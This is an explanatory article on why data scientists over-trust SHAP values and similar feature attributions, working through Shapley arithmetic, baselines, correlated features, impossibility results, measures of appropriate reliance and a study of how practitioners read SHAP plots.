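# Over-trust in SHAP values and other numerical explanations of AI decisions

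## What a SHAP value is and what over-trust in it means

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input, or *feature*, a number for its contribution to a particular prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and data scientists now use it widely through a free Python package. SHAP is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores inputs by their contribution to a prediction. It is also a *post-hoc explanation*, computed after training for a model whose workings people cannot read directly.

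Many people who use these numbers seem to trust them more than they should. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with SHAP or another tool, surveyed 197, and concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse both tools. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. To judge such a finding, readers need to know what the numbers mean and have some standard for how much trust is too much.

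Suppose a data scientist at a bank reads "age: +0.5" in the explanation of a loan prediction. She can conclude only that this applicant's age accounts for 0.5 units of the gap between the model's output and its average output over some reference group, under one particular rule for dividing credit among the features. It doesn't follow that older people repay their loans more often, that the model is right about this applicant, or that the output would drop by 0.5 if the applicant were younger. She also doesn't know yet what the units are, or whether a higher output means repayment or default is more likely.

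### The Shapley value

SHAP's rule for dividing credit comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. In 1953 he asked how a group of players should divide a payoff they earned together when what each player adds depends on who else is already there. He proposed letting the players join one at a time, crediting each with the change in the payoff when they join, and averaging these credits over every possible order. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

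Suppose a model has two features, A and B. When neither is known, the prediction is the *baseline* of 0.30, the average prediction over the reference group. With only A known the prediction is 0.50, with only B known it is 0.40, and with both known it is 0.80. If A is added first, it raises the prediction by 0.20, and B then raises it by 0.30. If B is added first, it raises the prediction by 0.10, and A then raises it by 0.40. A's SHAP value is the average of 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. B's is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, which is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the difference between the prediction of 0.80 and the baseline of 0.30.

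A doesn't change the prediction by 0.30 in any of these comparisons. Adding A alone raises the prediction by 0.20, and removing it from the complete model lowers the prediction by 0.40. Together the two features add 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.20 and 0.10), and the rule splits that surplus equally between them. So someone who reads A's value as "the prediction would fall by this much without A" gets the wrong number, even in a model this small.

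For any number of features the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the SHAP value of feature *i*, *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in that group, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features, both fractions equal one half, so A gets ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30, as before.

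Shapley derived the average from four conditions he thought a fair division should meet. The shares must add up to the whole payoff. Two players who add the same amount to every group must get the same share, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. If the players take part in two games, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. The average is the only rule that satisfies all four. These conditions concern fairness between players, which in SHAP are the features, not whether a bank treats its applicants fairly.

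Lundberg and Lee restated the conditions for explanations. *Local accuracy* requires that the baseline plus the SHAP values equal the model's prediction. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the input get a value of zero. *Consistency* requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are. Lundberg and Lee proved that the formula gives the only additive feature attribution with all three properties. This was their main argument for SHAP over LIME, an earlier tool that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. With its usual settings, LIME can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

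Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so to find the prediction "with only A known", the software keeps A at the applicant's value, fills in B with values from people in the reference group, and averages the model's predictions. An exact calculation would repeat this for every possible group of features. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so the software usually relies on shortcuts. Both the filling-in and the shortcuts can distort the SHAP values, especially when features are correlated, as age and years in a job are.

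### Units and baselines

The SHAP values in the example with A and B were in probabilities. Many yes-or-no models first compute their output in *log-odds*, and their SHAP values are often in log-odds too. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.90 has log-odds of about 2.20.

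On this scale, "+0.5" doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. It raises a probability of 0.50 (log-odds of 0) to about 0.62, a gain of twelve percentage points, but raises a probability of 0.90 (log-odds of 2.20) only to about 0.94. In both cases it multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which is not what most people picture when they see "+0.5" next to a probability. A data scientist who reads it as a gain of 50 percentage points overestimates the effect of age several times over.

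A SHAP value depends just as much on the baseline. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of repayment for each year of age, and the average age in the reference group is 40. An applicant of 50 then gets 0.05 × 10 = +0.5, the number on the data scientist's screen. If a colleague swaps in a reference group with an average age of 55, the same applicant gets 0.05 × (−5) = −0.25. Age now seems to count against the applicant, although the applicant, the model and the prediction haven't changed. A SHAP value is always relative to a reference group, but the label "age: +0.5" doesn't show which one was used.

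### The plots, and a model that needs none

Data scientists mostly see SHAP values in charts. The *global bar chart* ranks a model's features. Each bar shows the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many predictions, ignoring plus and minus signs. A bar of 0.3 can therefore stand for a feature that shifts every prediction by 0.3, or for one that shifts a tenth of the predictions by 3 and has no effect on the rest. The chart also doesn't show direction, so a long bar for age could come from a model that favours the old or one that favours the young.

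The *dependence plot* shows a single feature, such as age. Each dot is one person, with their age on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value of age on the vertical axis. If the dots for two 50-year-olds are at different heights, something else about those people changes the effect of age in the model. The plot describes the model's behaviour, which may not match the real world.

Two plot designs show the SHAP values for a single prediction. A *waterfall plot* starts at the baseline and adds one bar per feature, up or down, to reach the prediction. A *force plot* lays the same numbers along one line, with the features that raise the output on one side and those that lower it on the other. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, draw both for a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that their example passenger, who is 37 and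 paid $52.55 for the ticket, survives. They then ask which change would flip the prediction. Cutting the fare to $10 does. Readers might expect raising the age to 70 to flip it, since older people were less likely to survive, but it doesn't, because the passenger travelled first class. A waterfall plot divides up the prediction the model made and does not forecast what the model would do with another input.

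The readable alternative is the *generalized additive model* (GAM), a *glassbox model* that adds up one curve per feature, so anyone can look at the curve for age and see what the model adds at each age. A GAM is not necessarily less accurate. On census data about income, the GAM that Kaur, Nori and colleagues trained scored 0.907 on test cases, and the model they explained with SHAP scored 0.904.

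### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, while *reliance* is behaviour that an observer can record. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take this distinction from older research on automation, mainly by John Lee and Katrina See. In 2004, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A client may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it is still the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one piece of advice that looks wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, say that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

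Self-reported trust and actual reliance are loosely correlated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's subjective reliance on an AI system, measured with a questionnaire about trust and intentions, and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Subjective reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour, and its correlation with how often people used the system's explanations was weaker, at 0.26. This makes a trust questionnaire a poor substitute for a record of decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also cautions that users may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

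It also matters what a person trusts. The data scientist at the bank could trust the explanation tool, meaning she believes "+0.5" correctly describes what the model did with the applicant's age. She could trust the model, meaning she expects its predictions to be good across applicants. Or she could trust the single decision to grant or refuse this loan. These beliefs each need separate evidence. SHAP may correctly describe a bad model, and catching bad models is one of the main reasons to use it. If the values show that the model relies heavily on something irrelevant, a data scientist who trusts the tool has a reason to distrust the model. A model can also perform well on new applicants even if nobody can explain it correctly. And a model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is still wrong about five, and the bar chart does not show which five.

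People easily extend their trust in one of these objects to another. Schemmer and colleagues note that people sometimes take explanations as a general sign of competence, whatever the explanations contain. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI system's conclusion look less closely at its reasoning. SHAP's local accuracy probably adds to the problem, because values that add up exactly to the prediction look as if someone has checked them. But the sum is just as exact for a model trained on scrambled data, so it confirms only that the credit-sharing is complete, not that the prediction is any good.

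*Over-trust* is more trust than the evidence about the tool, the model or the decision justifies. Lee and See describe it as trust that exceeds capability. A high trust rating can't show over-trust on its own, because someone who gives SHAP six points out of seven may be right to do so. A researcher has to know independently how good the tool, model or decision is, and the simplest way to know is to make it faulty on purpose. Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults in the data and also showed participants explanations that they had manipulated into nonsense.

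*Over-reliance*, the matching error in behaviour, means following a system's recommendation when it is wrong. Research on automation adds two broader terms. *Misuse* means relying on a tool too much, in situations that do not justify it, and *disuse* means abandoning a tool that would have helped. Lee and See counted both as inappropriate reliance, and *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of work on explanations and decisions, treats disuse as the failure of relying too little. For example, a data scientist who stops using a package after one misleading plot may miss the next fault that the package would have exposed.

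A SHAP value does not recommend anything, so people show reliance on SHAP itself through acts such as approving a model for use after a glance at the bar chart. Reliance is easier to measure when a model recommends a decision and a person makes the final choice.

### Measuring reliance

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues apply this to yes-or-no tasks, where a final decision is correct if the person follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one, and incorrect otherwise.

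Imagine 100 loan decisions in which the AI's recommendation is right 80 times. A loan officer follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. She overrides the other 5 wrong ones, so she makes 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions, one more than the AI would have made alone. The bank then adds an explanation to each recommendation. With the explanations, she follows 78 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones. She overrides only 2 wrong ones, so she makes 78 + 2 = 80 correct decisions.

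| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 15 | 18 |
| All recommendations followed (of 100) | 91 | 96 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong ones followed) | 75% | 90% |
| Correct final decisions | 81 | 80 |

Agreement with the AI has risen by five decisions, and the number of correct decisions has fallen by one. A bank that counted only agreement, or asked its officers how much they liked the new screen, might call the explanations a success. But agreement doesn't determine accuracy, even roughly. The formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues imply that an officer who follows 91 of these recommendations could make anywhere from 71 to 89 correct decisions, depending on which nine she overrides.

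Experiments find similar patterns, though the net effect can go the other way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary sentences. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice also did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better detection of errors. People can score higher just by following an AI more often, as long as it is right often enough.

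The table has a blind spot, because it doesn't record what the officer would have decided alone. Some of the 15 wrong recommendations that she followed may have matched her own opinion from the start. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, then show the advice, then let them revise. They leave out all cases in which the advice agrees with the first answer, and compute two rates from the rest:

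- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Later experiments use the same formulas, including *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), in which lay people chose between diagnoses. One rate would not be enough because, as *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) points out, a user who strongly resists the AI may avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections.

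Suppose the officer's first answers were right in 70 of the 100 cases, 60 of the 80 where the AI was right and 10 of the 20 where it was wrong. Without explanations, she switched to the AI's right answer in 16 of 20 cases (RAIR 0.80) and kept her own right answer in 5 of 10 (RSR 0.50). With explanations, she switched in 18 of 20 (RAIR 0.90) and kept her own in 2 of 10 (RSR 0.20), so she gave up a correct answer eight times instead of five. In the table's other ten cases of "over-reliance", her first answer was already the same wrong answer as the AI's, so it would be odd to blame those on her trust in the AI.

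Schemmer and colleagues measured their rates in a study where 200 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw LIME's feature attributions as coloured words in the text. The explanations raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05), while RSR barely changed, from 72% to 69%. So these explanations helped people accept good advice without clearly making them worse at rejecting bad advice, which is a better outcome than the loan officer's. Average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without the explanations and 4.40 with them. People's behaviour seems to have changed while their stated trust did not, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

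A deeper objection to all of these rates is that they judge a person by whether the AI turned out to be right, which the person could not know at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and must choose between the human's answer and the AI's. It defines the level of reliance as the probability of taking the AI's answer when the two answers differ. People over-rely on the AI when their level is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and under-rely when it is lower.

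This can reverse the conclusion about whether someone over-relies on the AI. The officer and the AI disagree in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them. If nothing in the loan files helps to tell those 20 from the other 10, the rational policy is to follow the AI in all 30. An officer who did that would accept all 20 of the AI's errors. That is an over-reliance of 100% by the count in the table, but no over-reliance by the definition of Guo and colleagues. They argue that the usual definition has caused this kind of confusion in research. A human-AI team often scores worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little, but researchers who look for the cause see people accepting wrong advice and conclude that they rely on it too much.

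Now suppose the opposite, that the files contain enough to spot every error. The best possible score is then 90, because the officer and the AI are both wrong in the other ten cases. Guo and colleagues split the gap between a person's score and the best possible score into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Without explanations, the officer sided with the AI in 21 of the 30 disagreements. If she had sided with it equally often but chosen the best cases for it, she would have scored 89, so her reliance loss is one and her discrimination loss is eight. With explanations, she sided with it in 26 of the 30, and the best choice of cases would have given her 84, so the losses are six and four. The explanations hurt her by making her follow the AI too often, so if the bank trained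 her to read them more carefully, it would be addressing the smaller of the two problems.

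## How much trust SHAP values deserve

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a set of SHAP values as explaining only why the model gave this prediction rather than its average prediction. A data scientist trusts "age: +0.5" about as much as it deserves if she reads it as part of that explanation, and too much if she also draws conclusions from it about causes, other inputs, correctness or fairness.

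SHAP values can't separate right predictions from wrong ones. The software computes them from the model, the applicant's data and the reference group's data, and it doesn't need a record of who repaid their loans. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

SHAP values don't show what causes real outcomes either, because the software changes only the model's inputs, not applicants' lives. If the model has learned that people with a landline repay more often, having a landline gets a positive SHAP value, but the bank wouldn't reduce defaults by installing landlines.

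### The choice of reference group

In the earlier example with features A and B, the prediction was 0.80 and the baseline was 0.30. Suppose a colleague explains the same prediction against a different reference group, such as people whose loans the bank has already approved. The baseline becomes that group's average prediction, 0.70, and the predictions when only A or only B is known also change.

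| | First reference group | Second reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Only A known | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Only B known | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Both known | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SHAP value of A | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| SHAP value of B | +0.20 | +0.15 |

With the second reference group, A lowers the prediction by 0.05 whether it is added before B (0.70 to 0.65) or after it (0.85 to 0.80). Its SHAP value changes sign, as the value for age did when the reference group's average age rose to 55.

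Both sets of values are right. This applicant's A is good compared with that of all applicants, but slightly worse than usual among people who got loans.

The average may also be a strange baseline. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model may never predict it. If the model gives half the applicants a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the baseline is 0.5, and the SHAP values explain how an applicant's score differs from a score that no applicant gets. A rejected applicant would probably learn more from a comparison with approved applicants.

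### Correlated and duplicated features

Suppose the bank's data also contain feature C, an exact copy of B, such as the same income in another currency. The applicant's prediction is still 0.80 and the first baseline is still 0.30. If knowing C is as informative as knowing B, then under the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, B's SHAP value falls from 0.20 to about 0.083, and C gets the same value. A's value rises from 0.30 to 0.333.

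Together, the two copies get 0.167, which is less than B got alone. The rest of B's credit goes to A, because A now joins more often after B's information is already present, and in that case A adds 0.40. With nine identical columns in place of B, A would get 0.38 and each of the nine about 0.013. All nine would be near the bottom of a bar chart, although the information they carry is as useful to the model as before.

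This matters for fairness checks. Kumar and colleagues imagine that B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. An auditor who includes both features in the analysis finds a much smaller value for B than an auditor who includes only B, even though they are auditing effectively the same model.

Suppose a model uses feature B and ignores feature C, but anyone who knows C can work out B. The model's prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.50 once B is known. Whether C gets any credit for that rise depends on how the software fills in missing features. The *marginal* method fills in B from anyone in the reference group, regardless of their C, and gives +0.20 to B and 0 to C. The *conditional* method uses only people whose C matches the applicant's. Knowing C is then as informative as knowing B, so each gets +0.10.

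Researchers disagree about whether SHAP should credit a feature that the model ignores. Some of those Kumar and colleagues cite find this paradoxical. Others want it because it can expose a model that discriminates by proxy, for instance by using postcodes that reveal ethnicity. If such a model doesn't take ethnicity as an input, the marginal SHAP value of ethnicity is zero, so a zero doesn't prove that the model is fair.

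Both methods also have practical problems. Computing exact conditional values for *d* features requires knowing 2<sup>d</sup> distributions, so someone has to model how the features are related, and mistakes in that modeling end up in the explanation. The marginal method avoids this but uses impossible combinations of features, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data included no one like that, but the model's predictions for them still go into the SHAP values. A developer with something to hide can also deliberately make attributions misleading.

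A data scientist can't tell from the name "SHAP value" which method produced the number. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages. Kumar and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's paper, assumes that the features are independent and so approximates marginal averages. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, has a version for each kind of average.

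Correlation also makes rankings unstable. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can produce equally accurate models that rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short, computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. If one model relies more on age and an equally accurate one relies more on years in a job, a faithful ranking must put age first for one and second for the other, so it isn't stable. Leaving the pair unranked could keep the ranking stable, but would make it incomplete. A data scientist who reports that age matters more than years in a job may be reporting a result that another training run could reverse.

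### Changing an input

People often want an explanation because they want a different result, so they are strongly tempted to use attributions to work out how to get one. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) list Lundberg and Lee's method among those whose weights can sometimes be read as estimates of how much the output will vary when a feature changes. They also warn that such approximations mislead people who don't know where the approximations stop being accurate.

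Kumar and colleagues give a simple case where a large positive SHAP value doesn't mean that raising the input will raise the score. A model computes the score 2 − (*x* − 1)² from a single input *x*, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 and someone with *x* = 1 scores 2, so the SHAP value of *x* for that person is +2. They might reasonably decide to raise *x*, since it is above average and has a large positive SHAP value, but 2 is the highest possible score, so any change to *x* will lower it.

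Interactions between features cause a similar problem. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same SHAP value. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each input gets 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the prediction, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by 1%.

The proof that Shapley's rule is unique doesn't make SHAP values more trustworthy, because it depends on the condition about adding two games. Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists have called this condition mathematically convenient and less innocent than the others. It suits a model that adds up separate effects but is harder to justify when the effects multiply.

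Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The attribution method is *complete*, which is the same condition as Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.
2. The method is *linear*. If a model just adds up one function per feature, each feature gets the value it would get on its own.
3. The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some people in the reference group have values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
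4. The possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and to bend independently elsewhere.

SHAP satisfies the first two premises, and moderately large neural networks satisfy the last, so any SHAP value is compatible with any model behaviour near the applicant. Two models can both give income a value of +0.5 even if a higher income would raise the applicant's score in one and lower it in the other. No method that uses only the +0.5 to tell these two kinds of model apart is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

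If a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value must equal the prediction minus the baseline, which is the average prediction. For an applicant with a prediction of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.3, the SHAP value is +0.5 whether the model's curve is rising or falling at the applicant's position. Someone could reverse the curve's slope there without changing the SHAP value, as long as the applicant's prediction stayed at 0.8 and adjustments elsewhere on the curve kept the average at 0.3.

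The theorem covers the worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward models. In one of their two answers to this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues study a family of one-feature models too simple for the fourth premise to hold. They prove that, under certain conditions, the sign of the SHAP value differs from the sign of the curve's slope in more than a quarter of these models.

They also tested real networks, training ten on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For each of 20 test cases per dataset, they moved a feature up and down by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the model's output. Then they checked whether SHAP values predicted the direction of the change, and whether the features with large values were the ones the output was most sensitive to. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tables of data, LIME and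 simple measurements of the slope sometimes did much better, but on images no method beat guessing by much.

These experiments are evidence that the theorem matters in practice. The researchers didn't test boosted trees, so the results don't establish how often SHAP misleads people who use it on those models. Linear models are one clear exception to the theorem, because SHAP and the other methods recover the effect of a change exactly.

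Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. That conclusion doesn't follow, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a value near zero.

Their alternative is to change the inputs, run the model again and look at the output. For the Titanic passenger in the earlier example, one extra run with a $10 fare was enough. Harder questions can be answered the same way but take much more computation. Suppose the question is whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models where it can, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the inputs.

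### Features that cannot change a prediction

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to SHAP values even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. They use a definition from logic, in which a feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show that changing a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature. They then argue that a measure of importance should give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features a nonzero score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can violate both requirements, even for the same prediction.

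Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is 1. If feature 1 is "no", the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is "yes" and −0.5 when feature 2 is "no". When both features are "yes", the model predicts 1, and changing feature 2 would make no difference.

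The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. It is 1 when only feature 1 is known and 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and the output with both known is 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.50 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Feature 2 gets all the credit even though feature 1 decides the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) analyses a decision tree with four features in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. Later papers extend the result to continuous and differentiable models.

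The arithmetic is correct, but the premise about importance can be challenged. SHAP values and logical relevance may measure different things, an objection that Huang and Marques-Silva raise themselves. If you know nothing about this person, learning that feature 2 is "yes" raises the output you should expect from 0.75 to 1.25. SHAP averages over such states of partial knowledge, and 0.25 is the correct average. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people will still take the scores as a guide to what mattered for the prediction, and will be misled. This seems right, since that is the obvious way to read a ranked bar chart, but it makes the example a stronger argument against that reading than against the calculation.

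Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP, according to which it has contributed to discoveries in leading journals and Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. A citation count is weak evidence of rigour, since people would also cite a tool they over-trust.

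The critics would keep Shapley's formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the payoff that SHAP puts into it, which is the average prediction when some features are known. One of their replacements is a payoff of 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. With this payoff, feature 1 in the two-feature example scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0, as the logic requires.

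*The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced nuSHAP, a prototype that estimates these corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. They report essentially no correlation between the two. This fits the results for images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00, but overstates the disagreement overall, since the overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. Speed isn't an obstacle to using nuSHAP, which took 49 seconds per prediction on the digits, compared with 281 for SHAP, though SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

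The corrected scores also have limitations. For complex models, nuSHAP can check only a sample of the possible inputs, and its guarantees hold only for that sample. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), which proposes further scores of this kind, notes that the number of minimal explanations behind them can grow exponentially. The nuSHAP scores also can't be negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. A data scientist who wants to know why an applicant scored 0.50 above the average would still need SHAP.

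### Sampling error and false precision

The software's shortcuts on real models often involve sampling some of the groups of features and some of the people in the reference group. For instance, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 samples of feature groups and 100 samples of the data for their tables. TreeSHAP avoids sampling groups of features by using the structure of the trees.

In the example with A and B, A adds 0.20 in one joining order and 0.40 in the other. An estimate from 100 random orders would typically miss the true average of 0.30 by about 0.01. Reducing the typical error to 0.001 would take 10,000 orders, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The choice of people for the reference group adds more error. If predictions in that group have a standard deviation of 0.3, a baseline averaged over 100 people is typically off by 0.03, and some of this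 error carries over into the SHAP values. If a screen showed "+0.3047", the last two digits would therefore be noise.

The approximation error in SHAP values is easy to miss because the estimates usually add up exactly to the prediction minus the estimated baseline. Marques-Silva and Huang wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how good SHAP's approximations were, because researchers had not studied exact calculation in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva report that SHAP's estimates could differ significantly from the exact values where those were available.

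Some sampling methods come with an error guarantee. The one in nuSHAP lets the user set a maximum error and a small probability of exceeding it. Létoffé and colleagues chose 0.0015 for the error and 0.015 for the probability. The standard SHAP plots don't show a margin of error, but a data scientist can estimate it roughly by rerunning the explanation with a different random sample and seeing which digits change.

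### Where SHAP helps

SHAP is most dependable for models whose features don't interact. In a blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) described a talk by the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg about a proof that SHAP recovers the curves of a generalized additive model. This guarantee holds mainly for models that people could read without SHAP. If features interact, the explanation needs extra terms for the interactions, and for a large neural network the ordinary SHAP value becomes an average over billions of terms.

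For any model, the marginal method gives no credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. So if an applicant's file number has a marginal SHAP value clearly above sampling error, the model is using file numbers, and somebody should find out why. But a value of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. In the two-feature example of Létoffé and colleagues, the deciding feature got zero.

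Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP can guide investigations of this sort, but they doubt that it directly answers the questions that usually prompt them. Questions such as whether something went wrong in preparing the data, or whether the model would be more accurate without a feature, need a separate check.

| Question | Does a SHAP value answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why does this prediction differ from the average for this reference group? | Yes, given a rule for sharing credit and a treatment of correlated features |
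| Does the model use this feature? | Yes, if the marginal value is clearly not zero; a zero proves nothing |
| Would changing this feature change the prediction? | Not in general; run the model with the new value |
| Does this feature settle the prediction by itself? | No; test whether the prediction can change while the feature stays the same |
| Is the prediction correct? | No; compare predictions with real outcomes |
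| Does this feature cause the outcome in the world? | No; run an experiment or a causal study |
| Is the model fair? | No; compare its decisions and errors across groups |
| Is there a fault in the data? | No, but an odd value can show where to look |

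## How data scientists read SHAP plots

An odd SHAP value can show a data scientist where to look for a fault in the data. In the 2020 study that reported over-trust in SHAP, Kaur and colleagues tested whether data scientists use SHAP values this way. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. Then they built six of these problems into a practical task and watched 11 people attempt it.

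Each participant received a computer notebook containing a dataset, a trained model and a tool for explaining the model. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants used SHAP to explain a model made of boosted decision trees, and six used a GAM with its own charts. All had a printed tutorial. On average, they had spent two years in their current jobs and rated their familiarity with GAMs or SHAP at 4 out of 7.

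### The spike at age 38

Kaur and colleagues planted four of the six problems in the data and raised the other two through the questions they asked.

| Problem | Form it took in the task | Participants who found it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had the age 38 instead of their own | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
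| Redundant features | Two features recorded the same education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours came in groups of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too little to debug from | A question asked how to improve the model from 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants got credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing, but they still found only 11 of a possible 44 planted faults, compared with 18 of a possible 22 problems that the questions raised. Kaur and colleagues report that each person found 2.5 problems on average. Yet the participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

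Some of these faults directly distort SHAP values. Redundant features split the credit, so education looks less important than it is. Arbitrary groups also distort the values, and *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that someone can manipulate SHAP's output through a seemingly innocent choice, such as how to divide ages into groups.

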